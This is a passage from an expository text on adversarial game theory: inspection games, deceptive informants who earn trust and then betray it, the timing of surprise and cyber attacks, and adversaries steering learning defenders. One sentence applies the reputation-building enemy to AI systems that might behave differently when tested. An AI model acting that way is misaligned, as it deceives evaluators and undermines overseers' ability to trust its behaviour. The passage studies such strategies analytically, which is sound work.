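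The cap on the informed player's gain is weaker in this setting. To hold him to cav u, player 2 tracks her belief about the state and changes her play whenever that belief has moved far enough. She can calculate her belief only if she knows his plan. With average payoffs, she could keep a running record of the payoffs instead, but a payoff that depends on the whole history gives her no separate amount to record for each round. Castellon Koltun and colleagues give examples in which the game has no value, so no single strategy of hers holds him to cav u against every plan. Their result does not cover discounted payoffs. For weighted averages of the payoffs, *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) states without proof that every game with one informed player has robust optimal strategies.

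A second assumption is that the same defender stays for the whole game. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, replaces her with a series of defenders who each play briefly. If every new defender can read an accurate record of the intruder's actions, the long-run value is still cav u. If the record is imperfect, the intruder can sometimes earn strictly more than against a single long-term defender.

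The state may also change during the game. If someone moved the documents to a random room every day and only the intruder learned where, the guard could not use his choice on one night to guess where the documents would be the next. The intruder could use his information every night and succeed half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the documents stay put. Renault introduced a general model between these extremes, in which the state follows a Markov chain, meaning its next value depends only on its current one. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) obtains new results for this model by adapting methods from the study of persuasion.

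Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) pointed out that the theory characterised optimal strategies without offering algorithms to compute them. More recent work covers games in continuous time, such as a chase in which the runner has a secret destination that the pursuer must guess from the runner's path. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) cites a result that makes such games easier to compute. At any moment, the informed player needs to randomise over at most as many actions as there are possible states, so a runner with two possible destinations never needs to mix more than two directions. The uninformed player needs at most one more action than there are possible states.

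### Enemies who pose as friends

In the photograph game, the guard knows that the intruder has the information. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy whose target is unsure whether the spy has a secret source. The spy leaves the information unused for a while to seem ignorant, and the target then becomes less careful about hiding its plans.

A person's motives can also be secret. In *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), one person must decide whether to trust another, who may be a friend or an enemy, based only on the other's past actions. An enemy therefore has a reason to be reliable for a time and then exploit the resulting reputation. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applies the idea to politics, and the same concern arises about AI systems that might behave differently when tested.

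We can see the trade-off in a two-night example. Each night, an intruder picks one of two doors at random, and an informant who knows the choice names a door to the guard. The informant is a friend with probability 0.6 and an enemy with probability 0.4. A friend always tells the truth. On a night with stake x, the guard wins x if she watches the right door and loses x otherwise. An enemy's payoff is the negative of hers. Each morning, she finds out whether the tip was true.

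Without a tip she could toss a coin and break even. She follows a tip if it is more likely to be true than false, so she would follow this informant even if she expected every enemy to lie. An enemy who lies on the first night wins x₁ but exposes himself, and gets nothing on the second. If he tells the truth first and lies on the second night, he loses x₁ and then wins x₂. Waiting is better if

x₂ − x₁ > x₁, or x₂ > 2x₁.

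The second stake has to be more than twice the first because telling the truth makes him lose x₁ instead of winning it, a difference of 2x₁. The table shows different ways of dividing a total stake of 6.

| Stakes | Enemy's gain from lying at once | Enemy's gain from waiting | Guard's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on one night | 6 | – | 1.2 |
| 3, then 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2, then 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
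| 1, then 5 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |

If the stakes rise steeply, an enemy thus tells the truth while they are low and lies once they are high enough. With equal stakes, he should lie at once. Over more nights, he should lie on the night when the stake exceeds the sum of all earlier stakes by the most. If the stakes are 1, 2, 4 and 12, he gains 12 − 7 = 5 by lying on the fourth night and only 1 by lying on any earlier one. If they are 1, 2, 4 and 8, he gains 1 whenever he lies. An attacker with no identity to hide can also benefit from waiting for high stakes, for example if his attack works only once.

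In the table, the guard does best when the stakes double each night, because the enemy then gains nothing by waiting and has little to win by lying early. If she can spread a total stake of 15 over four nights as 1, 2, 4 and 8, the enemy can take only 1 from her, compared with 15 if the whole stake is on a single night.

*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds a similar pattern in a richer model, where the receiver of the advice has the hidden motive and the adviser stops giving useful information once the receiver acts on a bias. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the stakes start small and grow at the rate that leaves a biased receiver indifferent between betraying the adviser now and waiting. The greater the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes and the faster they grow. Unlike the guard and an enemy informant, both players in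 this model benefit from honest communication, so both want to spread the stakes over as many periods as possible.

### When the informant is probably an enemy

Suppose the probability that the informant is a friend is only 0.3, and the stakes are 1 on the first night and 5 on the second. If every enemy told the truth on the first night, a true tip would not change the guard's belief, and she would still have no reason to trust the second tip. An enemy can profit on the second night only if some enemies expose themselves by lying on the first, because then a true tip makes the guard more confident that the informant is a friend.

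In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth on the first night with probability 3/7. A true tip then raises the probability that he is a friend to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5,

while a lie reduces it to zero. This is partial revelation again, with a belief of 0.3 splitting into 0.5 and 0. The guard follows the first tip, which is true with probability 0.6. If it proves true, an enemy will lie on the second night, so the second tip is as likely to be false as true and she is indifferent about following it. She goes to the door he names with probability 0.7 and to the other door with probability 0.3. An enemy who has waited therefore expects 5 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.3 = 2 on the second night, exactly what the truth cost him on the first. He gains 1 in total whether he lies at once or waits, compared with 4 from waiting when the guard's trust began at 0.6.

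The guard can always ignore the informant and toss a coin, which limits her expected loss to zero. An enemy can gain at her expense only because some informants are friends, and she listens because she expects to gain more from friends' tips than she loses to enemies' lies. In the example with stakes of 1 and 5 and a 0.6 chance of a friend, she expects to gain 2 even though every enemy deceives her on the more important night. If she knew that all informants were enemies, the game would be zero-sum with a value of zero, and an enemy would gain nothing by being honest early on.

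## Limited resources and changing stakes

When the game could go on forever, Everett's hidden intruder had no best plan against a guard who could search only once. Now suppose the staff return after a fixed number of nights and find the intruder if he is still in the building.

Neither player has a secret, and both want a single prize. But the guard can search only once, so what she does tonight affects what she can do tomorrow. On the last night, he escapes if he runs and she doesn't search, or if she searches and he doesn't run. Each should therefore decide by tossing a coin, which gives him a 1/2 chance of escape. The table gives his chance of escape with two nights left.

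| | Guard searches | Guard waits |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder hides | 1 | 1/2 |
| Intruder runs | 0 | 1 |

The 1/2 in the top row is his chance of escape if the game reaches the last night, which happens when he hides and she waits. If he hides with probability p, he escapes with probability p when she searches and 1 − p/2 when she waits. These are equal at p = 2/3, so he escapes with probability 2/3. Replacing the 1/2 with 2/3 gives 3/4 for three nights. With n nights left, he should hide with probability n/(n + 1), which is also his chance of escape.

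With a hundred nights left, the intruder should run tonight with a probability of about 1 per cent. If he treated tonight as the last night, he would run with a probability of 50 per cent, and a guard who knew this could search tonight and cut the intruder's chance of escape from 99 to 50 per cent.

### Shapley's recursion

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the general model behind this calculation. A stochastic game has several states, and both players know the current one. In state k, they choose actions i and j at the same time. Player 2 pays player 1 the amount g(k, i, j), and the next state is k′ with probability q(k′ | k, i, j). If Vₙ(k) is the value of n rounds that start in state k, then

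Vₙ(k) = val [ g(k, i, j) + Σ q(k′ | k, i, j) × Vₙ₋₁(k′) ].

The sum is over the possible next states k′, and "val" is the value of the matrix game whose entries are in the brackets. V₀, the value with no rounds left, is zero.

*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) proves this in a few lines. Player 1 can guarantee himself the value of this matrix game by playing an optimal mixture in it now and an optimal strategy in the remaining rounds. Player 2 can hold him to the same amount in the same way. The players thus still solve one round at a time, but each entry of the matrix now includes a continuation value.

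In the matches Walker and colleagues studied, the future depended only on who won the point, so including it rescaled the payoff matrix without changing the optimal mixtures. In the hidden intruder's game, the future affects the payoff in only one cell, so the optimal mixture changes with the number of nights left.

Renault shows that the players still have optimal strategies that depend only on the state and the number of rounds left, not on how the game reached that state. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* describes Shapley's original version, in which every round has some chance of being the last, whatever the players do. Optimal strategies then depend on the state alone.

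We can see this by giving the staff no fixed date of return. Suppose that after every night on which he hides and she waits, they return with probability λ. If v is the intruder's chance of escape, the cell for hiding and waiting contains (1 − λ) × v, and the recursion becomes

v = 1 / (2 − (1 − λ) × v).

Renault solves a game with the same equation and finds v = 1/(1 + √λ). If λ is 0.01, the intruder escapes with probability 0.91 and should run with probability 0.09 every night. If λ is zero, the equation gives v = 1, a value that Everett's intruder can approach but not reach. *Stochastic games have a value* (Mertens and Neyman, 1982) proves that every stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a value in this weaker sense, even if it never ends and the players do not discount the future.

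### An endless game in which the record matters

In a game with no last round and no chance of stopping, a player may need to know more than the current state to play well. Renault's example is the Big Match, which can be described as a game between an inspector and a smuggler. Each night, the smuggler carries goods or stays at home, and the inspector decides whether to raid him. She can raid only once in the whole game. If she raids on a night when he carries goods, she scores a point for that night and every later one. If she raids on a night when he stays at home, she loses her powers and scores nothing from then on. Until she raids, she scores a point for each night he stays at home.

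If the game lasts n nights, the inspector can expect half a point a night, and she should raid on the first night with probability 1/(n + 1). If the game is endless and she raids with the same positive probability every night, the smuggler can stay at home until she wastes her raid, and she scores nothing from then on. If she never raids, he carries goods every night. A schedule that varies from night to night does no better, because he can stay at home until she is very unlikely ever to raid, and then start carrying goods.

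David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that she can come as close as she likes to half a point a night by making a raid more likely when his smuggling nights have outnumbered his quiet ones, and less likely when the opposite is true. The state is the same every night until she raids, so she could not use the state alone to decide when to act.

### Dresher's inspection game

In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, from the early 1960s, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied an inspector who could make only a limited number of inspections. He had in mind treaties that would let a country check only some of the items from an assembly line, or only some of the seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests.

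The game lasts n periods. The inspector can inspect in m of them, and the violator can break the rules in at most one. He gains 1 if he does so in a period without an inspection, loses 1 if she catches him, and gets 0 if he never breaks the rules. He can see when she inspects, so he always knows how many inspections she has left.

In a single period, the inspector has no reason to save an inspection, because using one does not lower her payoff in that period. If she played every period this way, she would use up her inspections at the start. The violator would then wait until she had none left and gain 1 for certain.

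Let V(n, m) be the game's value to the violator when n periods and m inspections remain. If m = 0, he can break the rules safely, so V(n, 0) = 1. If the inspector has an inspection for every remaining period, he obeys the rules and gets 0. With two periods and one inspection, the violator faces the following game in the first period:

| | He obeys | He violates |
|---|---|---|
| She inspects | V(1, 0) = 1 | −1 |
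| She does not inspect | V(1, 1) = 0 | 1 |

If he violates with probability q, he expects (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q when she inspects and q when she does not. The two payoffs are equal at q = 1/3, so V(2, 1) = 1/3. The inspector's optimal probability of inspecting is also 1/3.

With three periods, the bottom-left entry becomes V(2, 1) = 1/3 and the others stay the same. He now expects 1 − 2q if she inspects and (1 − q)/3 + q if she does not. These are equal at q = 1/4, so V(3, 1) = 1/2.

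Dresher found a formula that gives these values directly:

V(n, m) = C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. For two periods and one inspection, it gives 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, and for three periods it gives 2/(1 + 3) = 1/2.

The longer the game, the less likely the violator is to act at once. If the inspector has one inspection in n periods, he violates in the first period with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 1/3 for two periods and 1/4 for three. Waiting is worth more in a longer game because he has more time to profit if she uses her inspection early. The inspector is equally likely to inspect in every period except the last, when she is twice as likely to. With three periods, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

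### What watching is worth

Suppose the violator can't see the inspections. If he picks a period at random, the inspector catches him with probability m/n, so his expected payoff is 1 − 2m/n. She can hold him to this amount, or to 0 if it is negative, by choosing her periods at random. So with one inspection, the value is 0 for two periods and 1/3 for three. If he can see the inspections, the value rises by 1/3 in the first case and 1/6 in the second.

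| Periods | Inspections | Value if he can watch | Value if he cannot | Chance that he violates at once, if he can watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.006 |

With a single inspection, watching is worth 2/(n(n + 1)) to the violator. This shrinks quickly as n grows, because he would probably succeed without watching. If the inspector can cover half the periods, the violator gains nothing unless he watches, but watching still helps him because she may by chance use her inspections early. In a long game, she is unlikely to get far ahead of an even pace, so this advantage also shrinks.

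The recursion makes the game in the last row easy to solve. The inspector can place her 50 inspections in about 10²⁹ ways, but the recursion depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, so there are at most about 5,000 small games to solve.

### Repeated violations

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes a game in which a violator may break the rules several times, and each success can bring a different reward. The game ends when the inspector catches him, and the penalty is a fixed multiple of the reward he was trying to get.

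With three periods, one inspection, and rewards and penalties of 1, a violator who is willing to act twice expects to gain 3/4, compared with 1/2 for one who will act only once. He also acts sooner, violating in the first period with probability 5/12 instead of 1/4. If he is stealing nuclear material and needs two successful thefts to build a bomb, so that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, his expected gain falls to 1/4.

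In all three cases, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4. Von Stengel proves that the inspector's best strategy never depends on how many violations are planned or what they are worth. The recursion assumes that both players learn what happened in each period, but a real inspector would rarely find out about a violation in a period she did not inspect. Since she would do the same thing either way, she loses nothing by not knowing. Von Stengel also shows that this holds only if the penalty is proportional to the reward. Otherwise, her best strategy would depend on how many violations were still to come, and she would need to know about earlier ones to use the same solution.

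Another version drops the assumption that the players' interests are exactly opposed. If the inspector catches a violation, the treaty has failed, so she too may prefer that the violator had obeyed. Suppose an undetected violation costs her 1 and a detected one costs her 0.5, while the violator's payoffs are as before. With two periods and one inspection, he must now violate in the first period with probability 2/3 to keep her indifferent, and she expects to lose 2/3.

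She can do better by announcing her inspection probabilities in advance and letting a public random device decide when she inspects. She again inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, which leaves the violator indifferent between acting and waiting. If she raised this probability slightly, he would strictly prefer to wait, so in equilibrium he obeys as long as she has an inspection left. Her expected loss falls to 1/3, the chance that she uses up her inspection and he then violates safely. Michael Maschler first noticed this advantage. In the strictly competitive version, announcing the probabilities gains her nothing, by the minimax theorem.

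### When to use a surprise

The adversary may also have a resource that he can use only once, such as a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a government should risk such a resource and when it should save it for a more important event. For example, some writers have claimed that Britain let the Luftwaffe bomb Coventry to protect its secret reading of German codes, though Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute this.

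Axelrod illustrates the problem with a game in which a die sets the stakes and the player decides how high a roll to wait for before using the surprise. The player wins an average of 7 dollars by using it on any roll, 7.80 by waiting for at least a two, 8.25 for at least a three, 8 for at least a four and 6 for at least a five. Waiting for a six loses an average of 3 dollars.

These figures fit a game in which the player rolls a number s, then either uses the surprise and wins 2s, or holds it back, loses s and rolls again. Holding it back is worth V − s, where V is the value of the game, so the player should use the surprise if 3s is greater than V. With V = 8.25, s must be above 2.75, so the player needs a roll of at least three. As in Shapley's recursion, the player compares a gain now with the value of continuing, although here the opponent makes no choices.

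### Stealth and persistence

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted this model to secret flaws in an opponent's computer systems. An attacker who exploits such a flaw may reveal it, but one who waits may lose it anyway, because the target might find and repair it. They describe a resource by two probabilities:

- Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
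- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work if the attacker does not use it.

The attacker knows the current stakes, s, but only the probabilities of future stakes. Let w be the value today of one unit of payoff a period from now, and let V be the value of a working resource before the attacker learns the current stakes. Using the resource is worth s + wSV, and waiting is worth wPV. The attacker should therefore use it if

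s ≥ w × (P − S) × V.

The right-hand side is the expected future loss from using the resource now. Higher persistence raises this threshold and higher stealth lowers it, even though both make the resource more valuable.

To find V, suppose the attacker uses the resource whenever the stakes are at least T. Let π be the chance of this in any period, and G the average stakes when it happens. Then V = π × (G + wSV) + (1 − π) × wPV, which gives

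V = πG / [1 − wP + πw(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev consider an example where the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and w = 0.9. If P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, waiting for stakes of at least 3 gives π = 2/3 and G = 4.5, so V = 3/0.52, or about 5.77. No other threshold gives a higher V. The rule above gives the same threshold, because 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77 is about 2.08, so the attacker should act only on stakes of 3 or more. The rule also picks the best threshold for all the other combinations of stealth and persistence whose values they calculate.

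Waiting adds little in this example. An attacker who used the resource at every opportunity would get 5.47, only 5 per cent less. If the six possible stakes were instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy would be to wait for a stake of at least 8, which would yield 20.3, compared with 16.4 without waiting. Rare but very large stakes make planning ahead more valuable. If the stakes never change, the attacker should use the resource immediately and keep using it until it stops working.

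The rule depends on the assumption that today's stakes don't help to predict tomorrow's, and Axelrod noted in 1979 that a fixed threshold might not be optimal without it. Suppose a resource works only once and survives a period of waiting with probability 0.8. The stakes are 1 in peacetime, 3 in a crisis and 20 in a war, and a crisis always leads to war in the next period. In a crisis, the attacker should wait, because 0.8 × 20 = 16 is more than 3. But if a crisis follows a peaceful period only one time in a hundred, the resource will probably be useless before a war comes, so the attacker should use it in peacetime. The best policy is then to act at stakes of 1 and 20 but not at 3.

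### Four historical cases

Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to four events. The first is the Stuxnet worm, which damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. They judge its persistence to be low because it relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have repaired. It was also stealthy, escaping detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high. Under their model, early use is best in such a case, and Stuxnet was apparently used early. The second event is an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which they attribute to Iran. Stealth was low, but they argue that Iran considered the stakes high enough to act at once.

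Their third case is routine espionage that they attribute to the Chinese army, though China denies it. The stakes were moderate, so they suggest the army expected its methods either to become useless soon or to go unnoticed by many targets. In the fourth case, China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a detained fishing captain. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports and could probably have kept this power for years, but using it led other countries to invest in their own production. Under the model, China should have waited for much higher stakes, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that it acted too early.

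These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. No one measured stealth, persistence or the stakes beforehand, and in the espionage case, Axelrod and Iliev inferred them from the behaviour they wanted to explain. When the prediction failed, they attributed the failure to a mistake by China rather than a fault in the model.

The target is also passive in the model. A real defender can lower persistence by searching for flaws, which gives the attacker less reason to wait. Closer monitoring lowers stealth, which gives the attacker more reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low, because an attacker may be saving his best resources. Axelrod suggests that treaty writers can divide a withdrawal or disarmament into stages of similar importance, so that no stage is worth a surprise. The guard in the previous section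 could similarly spread the stakes to limit what an enemy informant could take.

### Budgets

Inspections and secret flaws come in whole units, but a player can divide energy or money more finely. Suppose two players start a best-of-three contest with 90 units of energy each. In each round, they simultaneously choose how much to spend. A player who spends a against an opponent's b wins the round with probability a/(a + b). Energy left at the end is worthless, unlike the coins in Sørensen's games, which were the prize.

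A player who cared only about the first round would spend the entire budget of 90 on it. Against an opponent who spent 30, this player would win the round with probability 90/120 = 0.75, but then lose the other two rounds and the match. Spending 45 on the first round and dividing the rest as well as possible would reduce the chance of winning the match from 0.5 to about 0.48. In equilibrium, both players spend 30 in every round, whatever the score.

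At the start of the match, a unit of energy saved for the third round is worth no more than a unit spent now. The third round decides the match, but the players reach it only half the time, and each of the first two rounds changes the chance of winning by 0.5.

If one player starts with 180 units and the other with 90, they should spend 60 and 30 in each round. The stronger player then wins each round with probability 2/3 and the match with probability 0.74. Both players always spend the same fraction of their remaining budgets, so the ratio between the budgets does not change.

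Hammond and Pete, in *Stake-governed tug-of-war and the biased infinity Laplacian*, prove a similar result for contests without a fixed number of rounds. Two players, Maxine and Mina, move a counter along a tree, a network without loops. Maxine starts with λ units of money and Mina with 1. On each turn, both stake part of their remaining money, and neither gets her stake back. Each wins the turn with a probability equal to her share of the total stake, and the winner moves the counter to a neighbouring point. Maxine wins the game if the counter reaches one particular end of the tree, and Mina wins if it reaches any other end. Economists have used games of this kind since 1987 to study firms competing for a patent.

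If Maxine could always stake λ times as much as Mina, she would win each turn with probability λ/(1 + λ), and the ratio of their budgets would stay at λ. The game would then reduce to one in which a coin with a fixed bias decides each turn. But the players stake at the same time, so Maxine can't keep to this ratio if Mina chooses her stakes at random, and it isn't obvious that the simple solution is an equilibrium.

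Hammond and Pete study a leisurely version of tug-of-war, in which players stake money to improve their chance of winning each turn, and chance cancels some of the moves after the stakes are paid. They prove that in equilibrium both players stake the same fraction of their remaining money. This fraction depends on the position and the ratio of their budgets. It is larger when winning the turn would improve a player's position more, and smaller when extra money would be more useful later.

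In the simplest case, the counter is one step from Maxine's end and one step from Mina's, so the first move that isn't cancelled decides the game. If chance cancels nine moves in ten, each player should stake a tenth of her remaining money every turn, and if it cancels none, each should stake everything.

On larger trees, removing the cancellations can change the form of the solution. Hammond and Pete give examples in which the game no longer reduces to one with a fixed coin. When every turn produces a move, one turn can change the position greatly, and a player may gain by departing from the common fraction. With frequent cancellations, each turn matters little and the players stake a small part of their budgets, so the balance between spending and saving changes gradually.

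## Defenders who learn, remember little or randomise badly

Suppose the guard goes each night to the door the intruder tried the night before. The intruder can then alternate between the doors and never meet the guard. He gets in with probability 0.9 at the front and 0.6 at the back, for an average of 0.75, more than twice the game's value of 0.36.

Each night he goes to the door that offers the better chance that night, given where he expects her to be. He would make the same moves if he treated every night as the only one, so he doesn't need a long plan to do this.

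A different guard gives him a reason to look ahead. If he tried the front last night, she tosses a coin to choose which to watch, but if he tried the back, she watches the back with probability 0.8.

| Door he tried last night | His chance at the front tonight | His chance at the back tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Back | 0.72 | 0.12 |

An intruder who always picks the door with the better chance of success ends up at the front every night, with a chance of 0.45. If he alternates between the doors instead, he gives up 0.15 on each back-door night and gains 0.27 on the night after, so his average rises to 0.51. The first strategy only predicts the guard's next move, while the second also steers her later moves, which makes it a long-horizon strategy. Prediction raises his average from 0.36 to 0.45, and steering adds another 0.06.

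The guard could prevent both by playing 60–40, but would then concede 0.36 a night even to an intruder who foolishly tried the front every time. A guard who wants to profit from such mistakes has to learn from the record, which a cleverer intruder can influence.

### What low regret guarantees

A player's regret is how much worse she did than the best single action would have done over the same rounds. Suppose the intruder tries each door on 50 nights out of 100. The guard would have conceded 50 × 0.6 = 30 entries on average if she had always watched the front, and 50 × 0.9 = 45 if she had always watched the back. If she conceded 37, her regret is 37 − 30 = 7.

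Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that low regret is enough to protect a player in a zero-sum game. The argument takes three steps. Let x be the mixture that plays each of the adversary's actions as often as he actually used it in n rounds. By the minimax theorem, the defender has a single action that holds x to the value V or less, so that action would have conceded at most nV over the whole record. The defender conceded this much plus her regret R, so the adversary's average is at most

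V + R/n.

In the guard's game, always guarding the best door in hindsight would have conceded less than nV unless the intruder had split his choices 40–60, as in his minimax mixture.

This bound holds however the adversary chooses his actions, even if he knows the defender's learning rule and plans the whole contest around it. Deng and colleagues call a learner no-regret if R/n shrinks to zero as n grows. Against such a learner, no plan can earn a lasting advantage per round.

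### Multiplicative weights

The multiplicative weights algorithm is a standard way to keep regret low. For each door, the guard keeps a score of how many entries she would have prevented, on average, by watching it every night. She watches each door with a probability proportional to e^(η × score), where η is a small number that sets how fast she reacts.

Suppose η = 0.0235 and the intruder has tried the front 60 times and the back 40 times. The scores are 60 × 0.9 = 54 and 40 × 0.6 = 24. The front's weight is e^(0.0235 × 30) ≈ 2.02 times the back's, so she watches the front with probability 0.67.

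For m actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret of this algorithm is at most

ln(m)/η + ηn/8.

The first term is the loss from starting without knowledge, and the second is the loss from reacting in steps. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.0235, which makes each term about 29.4 and the total 59, or about 0.006 per round. The intruder can therefore expect at most 3,659 entries in 10,000 nights, compared with 3,600 against a minimax guard. Luck alone produces a standard deviation of 48 entries. In a contest of 100 nights, with a suitably larger η, the bound is about 6 entries, or 0.06 per night, which is ten times the rate for 10,000 nights because the guard has less time to learn.

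In return, the learning guard can exploit a careless opponent. If the intruder tried the front every night, she would concede about 30 entries in 10,000 nights, while the minimax guard would concede 3,600.

### Can an adversary steer a learner?

The intruder could try the back for 6,000 nights and then the front for 4,000. Against a guard who uses multiplicative weights, he gets in 3,600 times in total, the same as he would expect against a minimax guard. She soon settles at the back, so he gets in only about 30 times in the first 6,000 nights. After he switches, she stays at the back almost to the end because of the long record of attempts there, and he gets in about 3,570 times.

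Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) explain why in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*. They first study a learner who adjusts her probabilities continuously. If H₁, …, Hₘ are the final scores of her actions, her total payoff is

(1/η) × ln[(e^(ηH₁) + … + e^(ηHₘ))/m].

The scores depend on how often the adversary used each action, not on the order. His losses while drawing her to one door cancel any gain he makes from it later. He can do equally well with a single fixed mixture, and Assos and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best one. Over the whole contest, it earns him at most ln(m)/η more than the value. In the guard's game, the best mixture gains him less than one extra entry over 10,000 nights, because she starts at 50–50 instead of 60–40.

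A learner who adjusts only once a round is slightly more vulnerable. In matching pennies, suppose the learner tries to match the adversary's coin, with η = 0.0235. If the adversary alternates heads and tails, her scores for the two sides are level before every odd round, and he wins that round with probability 0.5. Before every even round, the side he has just shown has the higher score, so she is slightly more likely to choose it. He shows the other side and wins with probability 0.506. This gives him 29 extra wins in 10,000 rounds.

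Here too he only needs to predict her. In every round he can show the side she is less likely to show, or either side if the two are equally likely. He would gain less by first building up a long run of heads, since each further head moves her probabilities less than the one before. Assos and colleagues prove that an adversary can gain an amount proportional to ηn in many other zero-sum games. The adversary must have a minimax strategy that leaves the learner indifferent between two actions, even though those actions do differently well against some action in its mix. A smaller η reduces this gain but slows her learning.

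### Following the leader

A defender who doesn't randomise might choose the action that would have done best so far. This rule, called follow-the-leader or fictitious play, can lose every round of matching pennies. Suppose the defender wins by matching her opponent, and she shows whichever side of the coin he has shown more often, or heads if there is a tie. He alternates, starting with tails. She shows heads, then tails, then heads, and never matches him. She would have won half the rounds by always showing the same side.

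A guard who follows the leader watches the door with the higher score. An intruder who knows this always goes to the other door. Each attempt raises the score of the door he tried, so the two scores stay close, which means he tries the front on 40 per cent of nights and the back on 60 per cent. He gets in with an average probability of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72, twice the value of the game. His minimax strategy has the same frequencies, so a guard who looked only at how often he tried each door would find nothing suspicious.

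Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) construct a longer trap in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*. In their example, a defender divides her protection between two targets, and an attacker strikes one or both. The game is not zero-sum because the two sides value the targets differently. The table gives the defender's payoff from the two divisions that matter.

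| | Attack on one target | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|
| All protection on target 2 | −1/4 | 3/4 |
| One third on target 1, two thirds on target 2 | 7/12 | 1/2 |

The first division is better if double attacks are more than 10/3 times as common as single ones. The attacker repeats a cycle of 13 rounds, with single attacks in rounds 2, 6 and 10 and double attacks in the rest. Just before each single attack, the first division has the better record, so the defender chooses it, although the second is better against a single attack. The single attack then gives the second division the better record, so she switches to it, although the first is better against the double attacks that follow. Keeping to either division would earn her 6.75 per cycle. Following the leader earns her at most 4.5, so her regret grows by at least 2.25 every cycle. Since the game is not zero-sum, the attacker does not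 necessarily gain what she loses.

Chen and colleagues add random noise to the record before the defender chooses the best division, so the attacker cannot tell when she will switch. Her expected regret is then at most a constant times √n, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. In the example, their bound is 8√(3n), which falls below the follow-the-leader defender's loss only after about 6,400 rounds. The actual regret may be well below the bound.

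### Steering when interests are not opposed

Outside zero-sum games, an adversary can sometimes make a large profit by steering even a no-regret learner. Deng and colleagues measure this profit against the Stackelberg value, the payoff the adversary would get by publicly committing to a mixture and letting the learner choose her best reply. In a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg value equals the ordinary value. The following table adapts their example, with the adversary's payoff first in each cell and the learner's second.

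| | Learner: left | Learner: middle | Learner: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary: top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Adversary: bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The adversary wants to play bottom while the learner plays right. But if he committed to bottom more than half the time, the learner would choose middle, and if he committed to it less than half the time, his expected payoff against right would be negative, so his Stackelberg value is zero.

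Now suppose he plays top for 500 rounds and bottom for 500 against a learner who usually chooses the action with the highest score.

| Rounds completed | Score of left | Score of middle | Score of right | Learner's next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

He gets nothing for the first 550 rounds and 2 in each of the other 450, for a total of 900. The first 500 rounds make middle look so bad that the learner ignores it until the end, even though it is now her best reply.

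Her regret is nevertheless zero. She gained 50 in the first half, lost it in the next 50 rounds and got nothing after that, and no single action would have earned her more than zero. Ordinary regret therefore doesn't measure his profit. If the game were zero-sum, his 900 would have been her loss.

Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much more she could have earned by replacing one of her actions with another wherever she used it. If she had played middle whenever she played right, she would have earned 450 more. Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with low swap regret holds the adversary to the Stackelberg value in every game, plus an amount per round that shrinks to zero. Algorithms that keep swap regret low are harder to run, because she has to track the rounds in which she used each action separately. A learner with only two actions doesn't need such an algorithm, because low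 regret then implies low swap regret.

Finding the best way to steer a learner can also be computationally hard. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find the best plan against multiplicative weights in general games, or even a plan that falls short of the best by a small fixed amount per round. They encode a travelling salesman problem in a game, so that a good plan for the adversary would reveal a short tour. Efficient methods exist for special cases, such as games with two actions per player. The hardness result assumes that the adversary knows the learner's algorithm. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, a 2026 paper, the adversary instead receives advice about the algorithm.

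### Policy regret

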